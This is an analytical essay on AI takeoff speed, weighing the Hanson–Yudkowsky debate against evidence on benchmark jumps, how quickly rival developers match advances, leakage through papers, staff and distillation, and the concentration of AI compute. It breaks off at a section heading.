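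AlphaGo Zero's gain in playing strength was also smaller than its reputation suggests. DeepMind rated its programs on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. The version that beat the European champion in 2015 rated 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 rated 3,739. A version called Master reached 4,858 in early 2017, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, the smallest of the three gains. AlphaGo Zero was remarkable mostly because it learned without human games.

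Yudkowsky complained that Hanson could always answer that such systems were still narrow, and that things would change once they became general. He asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. In response, Hanson proposed his citation test.

### Candidates for a second lump

Large-scale pretraining may be a second lump. Developers found that a model trained on a huge amount of text could do many tasks without separate training for each. The effect was very broad, but much of it came from spending. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, and that this accounted for slightly under two thirds of the combined growth from compute and better methods. Compute doubled roughly every six months, so that part of the advance arrived steadily.

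The balance may have changed since then. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

Reasoning models are a better candidate. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens what led to good ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain is equivalent to using about 10 times the pretraining compute, although the models cost more to run.

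The gain shows up in capability scores. On the scale that Ho and colleagues (2025) built, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 2.16 about three months later, a rise that would take nearly eight months at the average rate of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, uses a different scale to compare GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

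The research group Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on three of its four measures, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks. Those tasks allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on such conditions in training. Reinforcement learning may therefore have helped most with the kinds of task that developers chose to train models on.

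Reasoning was a real lump, but its gain of 10 is no larger than the gain from six years of better data, and much smaller than the transformer's. Progress since reasoning arrived has come in modest steps. The best score in Epoch AI's capability index rose from about 145 in March 2025 to 159 in March 2026 through eight successive records, each adding less than three points. The largest step equaled a little over two months of progress at the year's average pace.

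The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, but at Anthropic only in late 2025. If Anthropic was adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, the two accelerations came from one advance and shouldn't count as two in a row.

### Whether crowded fields jump

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has debated takeoff with Yudkowsky, argues that we should expect modest steps. If a technology is obviously valuable, many people will work on it from many directions. In fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual by most measures. Christiano thinks anyone who expects AI to jump needs a specific reason, like the one physics provides for nuclear weapons, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky has given one.

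Christiano accepts that new approaches replace old ones, but a new approach usually starts out worse, and in a large field people notice and invest in it well before it becomes the best. Solar panels, digital computers and deep learning all went through such a period. A private team can still surprise outsiders by working for years before it announces anything, but surprises of a given size matter less as a field grows.

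One critic objected that a new idea could speed up later progress without causing an immediate jump, which would make any forecast based on the old trend wrong. The transformer fits this description well. Christiano replied that AI might look quite different in twenty years but was unlikely to change that much in five. He also stressed that he was predicting only that progress would be smooth, not that AI would be safe.

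Yudkowsky argues that there is a special reason to expect AI to advance in a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which he argued that when an AI improves its own thinking, the process should either soon run out or take off. Anything in between would require an unlikely law of diminishing returns. He also took the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a hint that intelligence has a threshold, and he has noted that startups sometimes succeed where large companies with more money have failed.

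The same essay grants that an AI better than humans at everything could improve itself quickly, but denies that this implies a jump, because weaker AIs will speed up research a little before any AI can speed it up enormously. It finds that real jumps come from physical thresholds, as with the atomic bomb, or from neglect, as with powered flight, which few people were working on when the Wright brothers succeeded. Guns, by contrast, started out worse than crossbows and improved gradually over centuries.

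AI is no longer neglected, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on there being a threshold. His startup example is weak because Christiano agrees that small firms sometimes leap ahead. Christiano argues only that these leaps account for little of total progress.

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on one forecast they both recorded in 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. As a test between their views, this result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is modest evidence. Progress can also be faster than forecast without any jump.

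### The fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides striking recent evidence of a jump. It reports OpenAI's pretraining losses, which are normally secret. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%, has since begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

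In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the independent evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the record of losses for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, we would expect the decline to slow, because each further reduction in loss usually takes more compute than the last.

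The acceleration is real, but it may not come from one large discovery. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a drop that would have taken more than three years at the average rate before 2026. Progress before 2026 was therefore uneven too, with one large drop in loss followed by much slower improvement.

OpenAI may also have been catching up with its own research. Another pseudonymous commentator, gw (2026), notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its training problems and then applied everything it had learned in the meantime, many ordinary improvements would have shown up as one big drop.

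This explanation fits the timing, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how much each improvement contributed. If it is right, it still matters for a takeoff, because a company that saves up many small advances and applies them together can surprise its rivals almost as much as one that makes a great discovery.

The Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that OpenAI's language-model loss departs from its earlier trend, while two general indexes of capability do not. To explain the gap, METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem.

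Loss also leaves out any improvement made after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a given pretraining loss still rose about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

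### When steady gains produce abrupt results

Even if every innovation is small, a model's success on a particular task can appear suddenly. In the formula that Ho and colleagues (2025) used, a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s measures how similar in difficulty its questions are. The score stays near zero while the model is much too weak, rises quickly as C passes D, and then levels off near 100%. If s is 10, the score goes from 5% to 95% while capability rises by about 0.6 units, or 13 months of steady progress. On a benchmark with a wider range of questions, the same progress would produce a slower rise.

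The effect is stronger when a task has many steps and a failure at any of them ruins the attempt. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time will finish a 50-step task only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Agents can often notice a mistake and try again, which weakens the effect.

Suppose testers give two models ten attempts each at breaking into a simulated company network, which takes 50 steps. The older model completes each step 90% of the time and will probably fail in all ten attempts. The newer one completes each step 99.9% of the time and will probably succeed at least nine times.

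Steady improvement in the individual steps of a task is enough to take a model from no successes to almost constant success, even though the change looks like an enormous jump. Success rates alone therefore can't show whether a model has gained a new ability or has only become more reliable. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), for example, described two coding models from late 2025 as only incrementally better than earlier ones, yet found that many much harder problems suddenly became possible.

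This weakens the link between small innovations and small advantages. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a rival 0.2 units behind would reach the same capability about four months later at the usual pace. For part of that time, the leader might break into networks that the rival mostly could not, even though neither had made a great discovery.

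## How fast rivals reproduced each advance

Hanson's argument depends above all on rivals catching up quickly. AI allows a fairly direct test of this, because developers usually announce what a new model can do, and the announcements are dated.

The table covers five advances. A rival counts as matching an advance if it reported results about as good as the original's on the main tests its developer used. The dates are from the developers' papers and announcements, and the brackets give the lag in calendar months.

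| Advance | First shown | First match by a rival | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero: superhuman Go without human games | October 2017 | Facebook's ELF OpenGo, May 2018 (7) | The same program |
| GPT-3: many language tasks without separate training | May 2020 | AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, August 2021 (15) | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 (24), for approved researchers only |
| GPT-4: high scores on professional and academic exams | March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (9) | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (16) |
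| OpenAI's o1: long reasoning before answering | September 2024 | Preview of DeepSeek-R1, November 2024 (2), on mathematics | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4) |
| Claude Mythos Preview: complete cyberattacks without human help | April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 (under 1) | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 (4) |

The last row applies the criterion loosely. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish, and reports that similarly capable models have now arrived. But on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and GLM-5.3 scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If matching requires an equal score, neither GPT-5.5 nor GLM-5.3 quite matched Mythos Preview, although some of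 these scores come from only a few tests.

Rivals matched the two latest advances much faster than the earlier ones, partly because the field has grown and more companies are able to try. The speed also depends on the kind of advance. A rival had to pay for an enormous training run to match GPT-3, at a time when few people thought one worthwhile, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek could match o1 by applying reinforcement learning to a language model it already had.

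However, five hand-picked cases can't establish a trend, and the table can include only announced advances. If a company has found a better training method and kept it secret, outsiders can't measure how long rivals took to reproduce it.

### How an advance gets out

Rivals used to learn much of what they needed to reproduce an advance from published papers. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero's method in enough detail for Facebook's researchers to rebuild the system, and their program won all 20 of its games against top professionals. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and a good account of its training data. The company's GPT-4 report left out both, citing competition and safety, and OpenAI later hid o1's full reasoning from users.

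Developers of open-weight models now publish much of what the leaders keep secret. DeepSeek explained in its R1 paper how it had trained a model to reason, mainly by rewarding correct answers, while OpenAI had kept the details of o1's training to itself. Leakage therefore equalises developers less than Hanson assumed, because a secretive leader can read everything its followers publish while sharing nothing itself, which may help it stay ahead.

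People who change jobs also spread ideas that papers leave out. Several of the researchers behind GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later Anthropic had a model that rivalled GPT-4. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Engineers can't legally take code with them, but they can remember which experiments failed, and that alone may save a new employer months.

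A rival can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model, a practice known as distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it so powerful.

How much distillation contributes is disputed. American developers strengthened their defences against it in 2026, and for about two months Chinese companies released nothing that attracted much attention. Critics took the lull as a sign that Chinese progress had depended on copying. In late October, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored close to the best American models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls it the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, and reports that Moonshot attributed the previous Kimi model's gains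 to original changes in architecture. The case is suggestive, but Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before the defences were strengthened.

Competitors also share suppliers, so some improvements reach them all, as new machines did in the paper mills. Nvidia sells chips to most of these competitors, although access to the best chips is far from equal. Firms that build practice environments for AI models can sell to several laboratories at once.

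Theft is the least predictable channel. In 2023 somebody leaked the parameters of Meta's first Llama model about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. The next year, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology. A rival that obtains a model's parameters gets the whole capability at once, without having to understand how the developer produced it, but doesn't gain the skill to build the next model. If it relies on theft, it has to steal again to catch up.

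### Two proofs in four hours

A leader can also lose its advantage without a leak if a rival makes the same discovery independently. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, American time, and that OpenAI released its own 3 hours and 47 minutes later. VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, means that no reasonable number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute certain simply described polynomials. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1979.

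*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) explains that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. OpenAI therefore probably didn't just rework Anthropic's paper that afternoon. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research model produced Anthropic's proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

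The two companies published within four hours of each other, but they may not have found their proofs that close together. If each had been equally likely to publish at any moment in a given year, the chance of a gap that short would have been about one in a thousand. More likely, OpenAI had a proof ready, or nearly ready, and released it when it saw Anthropic's. OpenAI may have found its proof that week or months earlier. Either way, both companies had solved a 47-year-old problem by the end of the same day.

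A month earlier, on 26 October, they had both similarly announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) recounts. The hypothesis was a 27-year-old assumption about how quickly the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows with their size.

Such pairs are less surprising when two companies use similar methods and read the same mathematical literature. Continuous oil cracking also had several inventors. An idea that becomes easy for one well-equipped laboratory to find tends to become easy for others too, which supports Hanson's view. But both pairs involve the same two companies, so they are weak evidence of how far behind everyone else was.

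### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are useful for measuring leakage because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first matched or beat an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to when the developer released the open model's weights. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

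The gap widens again after each release, because closed models keep improving while the open one stays the same. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

The gap looks twice as large in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of March and April. Part of the difference from Raschka's figure comes from the choice of dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*), so it was only around four or five months behind at release. By the same measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The models also differ, because Moonshot did not release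 Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until November, after Barry's comparison.

It isn't clear that cybersecurity skills are especially hard to copy. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. Its overall abilities resembled those of a closed model from about six months earlier (December 2025), while its cybersecurity skills resembled those of one from about four months earlier (February 2026).

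The length of the task may matter more than the subject. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found it four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up.

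Epoch AI put the average gap across many subjects at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a change too small to tell us much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

### What matching a score misses

A developer can prepare a model for a public test, either deliberately or by accident when the questions end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. If the private benchmarks are the better guide, public benchmarks can make the gap look about half as long as it is.

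Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those. No model could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards.

The measured lag also depends on how one combines the tests. In Raschka's comparison, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. But on a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. No open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek released V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o. Llama was 16 months behind the original GPT-4, the baseline used in the table above.

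All of these estimates are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. Closed models gained 31 points on Raschka's index in the three months after they passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's level. A developer improving at half that rate would need six months to gain as many points. When progress is speeding up, a backward-looking gap may stay at three months while the difference in ability grows.

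### Following is easier than overtaking

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, produced the model that came within five points of Mythos Preview on the cybersecurity index four months later. Such a short delay is hard to explain unless much of the knowledge leaks or followers can rediscover it cheaply.

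A follower has advantages that disappear once it catches up. It knows that the goal is reachable and roughly what the result looks like, so it can skip many failed experiments. It may also be able to train on the leader's answers, a method called distillation. None of this helps it find an advance that nobody has made. 佘 describes the usual view of distillation as a way to catch up but not to take the lead. The newsletter Interconnects similarly describes open models as always catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

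Followers sometimes pass individual leaders. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that no open-weight model had scored so highly relative to the leaders before. But it passed OpenAI and Google by only two points on one index, and by Raschka's measure the closed models were well ahead again within weeks.

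Followers can prevent a local takeoff by staying close enough to the leader, even if they never overtake it. But if none of them does, the same company keeps the lead through successive advances, and the outcome depends on whether its lead, measured in months, ever becomes long enough to use.

### Models that outsiders can't use

Public gaps start from the day a company releases a model, which may be long after the company first had it. Suppose the leader waits L months before releasing a model, and the follower waits F months before releasing one as good. If the public gap is P months, the real gap is

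P + L − F

If a follower publishes three months after the leader, but the leader waited six months to publish and the follower waited one, the real gap is eight months.

Such delays can be long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, although it used some of that time to improve the model. But followers also delay announcing their models. By December 2020, DeepMind had a language model called Gopher that was larger than GPT-3 and better on most tests, but it published nothing about Gopher for a year. If Gopher counts as the first match, a rival caught up with GPT-3 in about seven months instead of the 15 in the table.

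Unpublished models may now matter more than they did then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They describe unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything the public can use. Staff are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. If the sources are right, open-weight developers are behind the leaders' best work by considerably more than Raschka's three months. Mills gives no test scores for the internal models, so the size of the gap is unknown.

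For a local takeoff, it matters whether one company has such a lead or several do. Mills describes Anthropic and OpenAI as in much the same position, and the paired proofs suggest that their internal models are comparable in at least one demanding field. The Riemann hypothesis may be an exception, because an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of it with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. That may reflect a real advantage, but a company has little reason to finish its own proof of a famous theorem after a rival has announced one.

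Google's position is harder to judge because nobody outside the company knows what unreleased models it has, which is also true of the Chinese developers. Its public Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index in October, against 169 for the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In May, Epoch AI estimated that eight points corresponded to about four months, so Google's public models were perhaps six weeks behind.

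The evidence therefore fits a small group of companies pulling ahead together better than it fits one company pulling ahead alone. This counts against a local takeoff, but it also falls short of Hanson's picture, in which innovations soon spread through a whole industry. A group of two or three companies can lose a member, merge or agree to share their work, and any of these would leave power more concentrated than one would expect from the number of capable models.

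Keeping a model internal also closes off some of the ways rivals have caught up. They can't train on its answers or study what it does for customers. Better security makes theft harder, and Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Rivals would have to rely mainly on their own discoveries and on staff who leave the developer. Rivals matched o1 and Mythos Preview quickly after the developers had announced what the models could do, so those cases are weaker evidence about how soon rivals would match a model they had never heard of.

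## How concentrated computing power changes the argument

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about a small team with a brilliant idea. Today's leading AI companies run their models in data centres that draw as much power as large cities, and the biggest companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. This changes how two factors on Hanson's list apply: unequal resources, and the tendency of earlier wins to bring in more resources. It also casts doubt on his assumption that a project would start with a tiny share of the world's resources.

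### Who uses the world's AI chips

The standard unit of AI compute is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column divides these figures by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference estimate of all AI compute running worldwide at the time.

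| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI, since their estimated ranges overlap so much. The world total is uncertain too. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. On the lower total, the five developers used about half of the world's AI compute instead of 38%. Much of the rest probably went to smaller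 developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

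All five owners are American, although some of their data centres are abroad. China's share is harder to estimate, partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that America and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind the notable models in Epoch AI's database. Chinese developers have much less income to spend on chips. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

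The shares can change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, and the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 alone. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year.

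### Cheap final runs and costly experiments

Against this background, surprisingly little compute goes into a single model. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A later clarification said that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong user in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). One reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

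Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns operations into money:

cost = operations × price per chip-hour / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

If each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 15% to 35% (chips spend much of their time waiting for data), a run of 10^26 operations takes 80 to 190 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, it costs $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run with a lot of it would cost more. Even so, Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have finished such a run in about three to seven days.

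Kaplan's figure fits poorly with the usual estimates of growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so three years of fivefold growth would take leading runs past 10^27. Either a few of Anthropic's models are far larger than the rest, or its training runs have fallen well below the trend. Kaplan thinks outside estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

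He credits recent gains mainly to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible because finding a better algorithm takes many experiments. Suppose a company tests 400 ideas, each with a fiftieth of the compute used in the final run. Together, the tests use eight times as much compute as the final run. The tests can't all be tiny, because some improvements become apparent only at large scale. Compute therefore limits how many ideas a company can try, and the ideas that work reduce the compute needed for the final run.

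Real budgets look much like this example. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs of the models it released. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

A company that can learn from the leaders should skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Both companies spend over three quarters of their research compute on work other than final runs, which they wouldn't need to do if leakage were complete, so followers evidently still have to work out a good deal for themselves.

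Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of what unequal resources do to research. Progress in software is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is the compute available for research. A company with the same researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's rate. To keep up, it would need between six and seven times as many researchers. The exponents are rough, and the model leaves out copying, which is how companies with a tenth of the compute have stayed as close as they have.

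This is a problem for the original takeoff story. Thousands of companies could pay for one run of 10^26 operations, so a small project could reproduce an advance once it knew the method. But it could not afford the experiments that would probably be needed to discover the method.

### A larger starting share

Today's leaders would start with much more than the millionth of the world's resources assumed in the earlier example, but how close they are to parity depends on which resource matters. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, around 0.06% of world output. To reach parity, that revenue would have to double about 11 times relative to everyone else's output. OpenAI's 11% share of the world's AI compute would have to double only three times.

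With monthly doublings, as in that example, a project that started from Anthropic's share of output would need 11 months instead of 20. One that started from OpenAI's share of compute would need only three, so a six-month lead would be more than enough.

Share of output is the better measure as long as a project needs mines, factories and farms that other people run. Share of compute becomes more relevant as AI does more of the world's thinking, because the number of chips a company has then determines how many AI workers it can run. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running at once on leading models. A company with a tenth of those chips would have between 3 million and 17 million tireless workers, more than the number of researchers any employer has ever had.

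But the project could not double its stock of chips every month. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, takes about two years to build. For the first year or two, nearly all the growth would have to come from better software running on the same chips, unless the project could rent or seize other people's chips.

### Whether early wins compound

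Concentration also makes a local takeoff more likely by reducing the number of projects that could stop one. A gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, which few companies or governments can afford. Epoch AI has asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference with better methods. Followers can copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can also copy theirs, and sharing methods doesn't narrow the tenfold gap in compute. Training on a leading model's answers helps followers more than leaders, but probably only by a factor of a few. A follower that learned a new method the day it was released might still need three months to train a model with it.

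Successful companies can then buy more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's higher estimate. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Their revenue has grown fast enough to make this conceivable. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

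The same figures are evidence against the idea that whoever leads will keep pulling ahead. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had less compute and less revenue than OpenAI. By the following summer it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, with a reported rate of $65 billion against a little over $40 billion. Google has owned more AI compute than anyone else without building a clear lead in models. SpaceX has the largest known AI data centre and rents some of its capacity to competitors. Resources have had a much clearer effect on which companies can compete than on which one leads.

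The leaders' share also can't keep growing indefinitely. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. According to Epoch AI, quadrupling their computing power every year would then require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually. Doubling each year from about $1 trillion in 2027 would bring that spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of current world output. That would be possible only if AI had already greatly sped up the economy, in which case many other firms would probably have grown too.

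### Landlords, lenders and customers

Hanson listed dependence on one another's inputs among the factors that narrow a lead, and the leading AI companies depend on many others. They need Nvidia or Google to design their chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC to make most of them, and utilities to supply the power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers from a draft of its prospectus, including $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft and at least $160 billion for chips from Broadcom.

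Some of these suppliers are also competitors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. Either company can cancel it on 90 days' notice. The capacity includes a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A rival supplier that feared Anthropic was about to pull far ahead could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months.

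Money is also a constraint. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. It expects to spend about $448 billion of that by the end of 2030, or over $100 billion a year, while its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion. The company warned investors that it may take on these obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized." Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is bound by its contracts but its customers can leave at any time.

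This constraint may not be close to binding. Rubio-Licht attributes Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in that quarter largely to computing costs, but these were under $10 billion, so most of the loss must have had other causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains an even bigger loss in the first half of the year as an accounting effect of the company's rising share price, and notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, also thinks a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of compute.

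Depending on suppliers restrains a leader only if they would use their power, and they have reasons not to. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt behind chips that Anthropic leases, so it could lose a lot of money by cutting Anthropic off. Suppliers would also have to notice the danger in time. Still, a company that rents its computers from its competitors cannot stop dealing with the outside world for long, whereas UberTool could work in isolation with only one investor.

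### What outsiders can see

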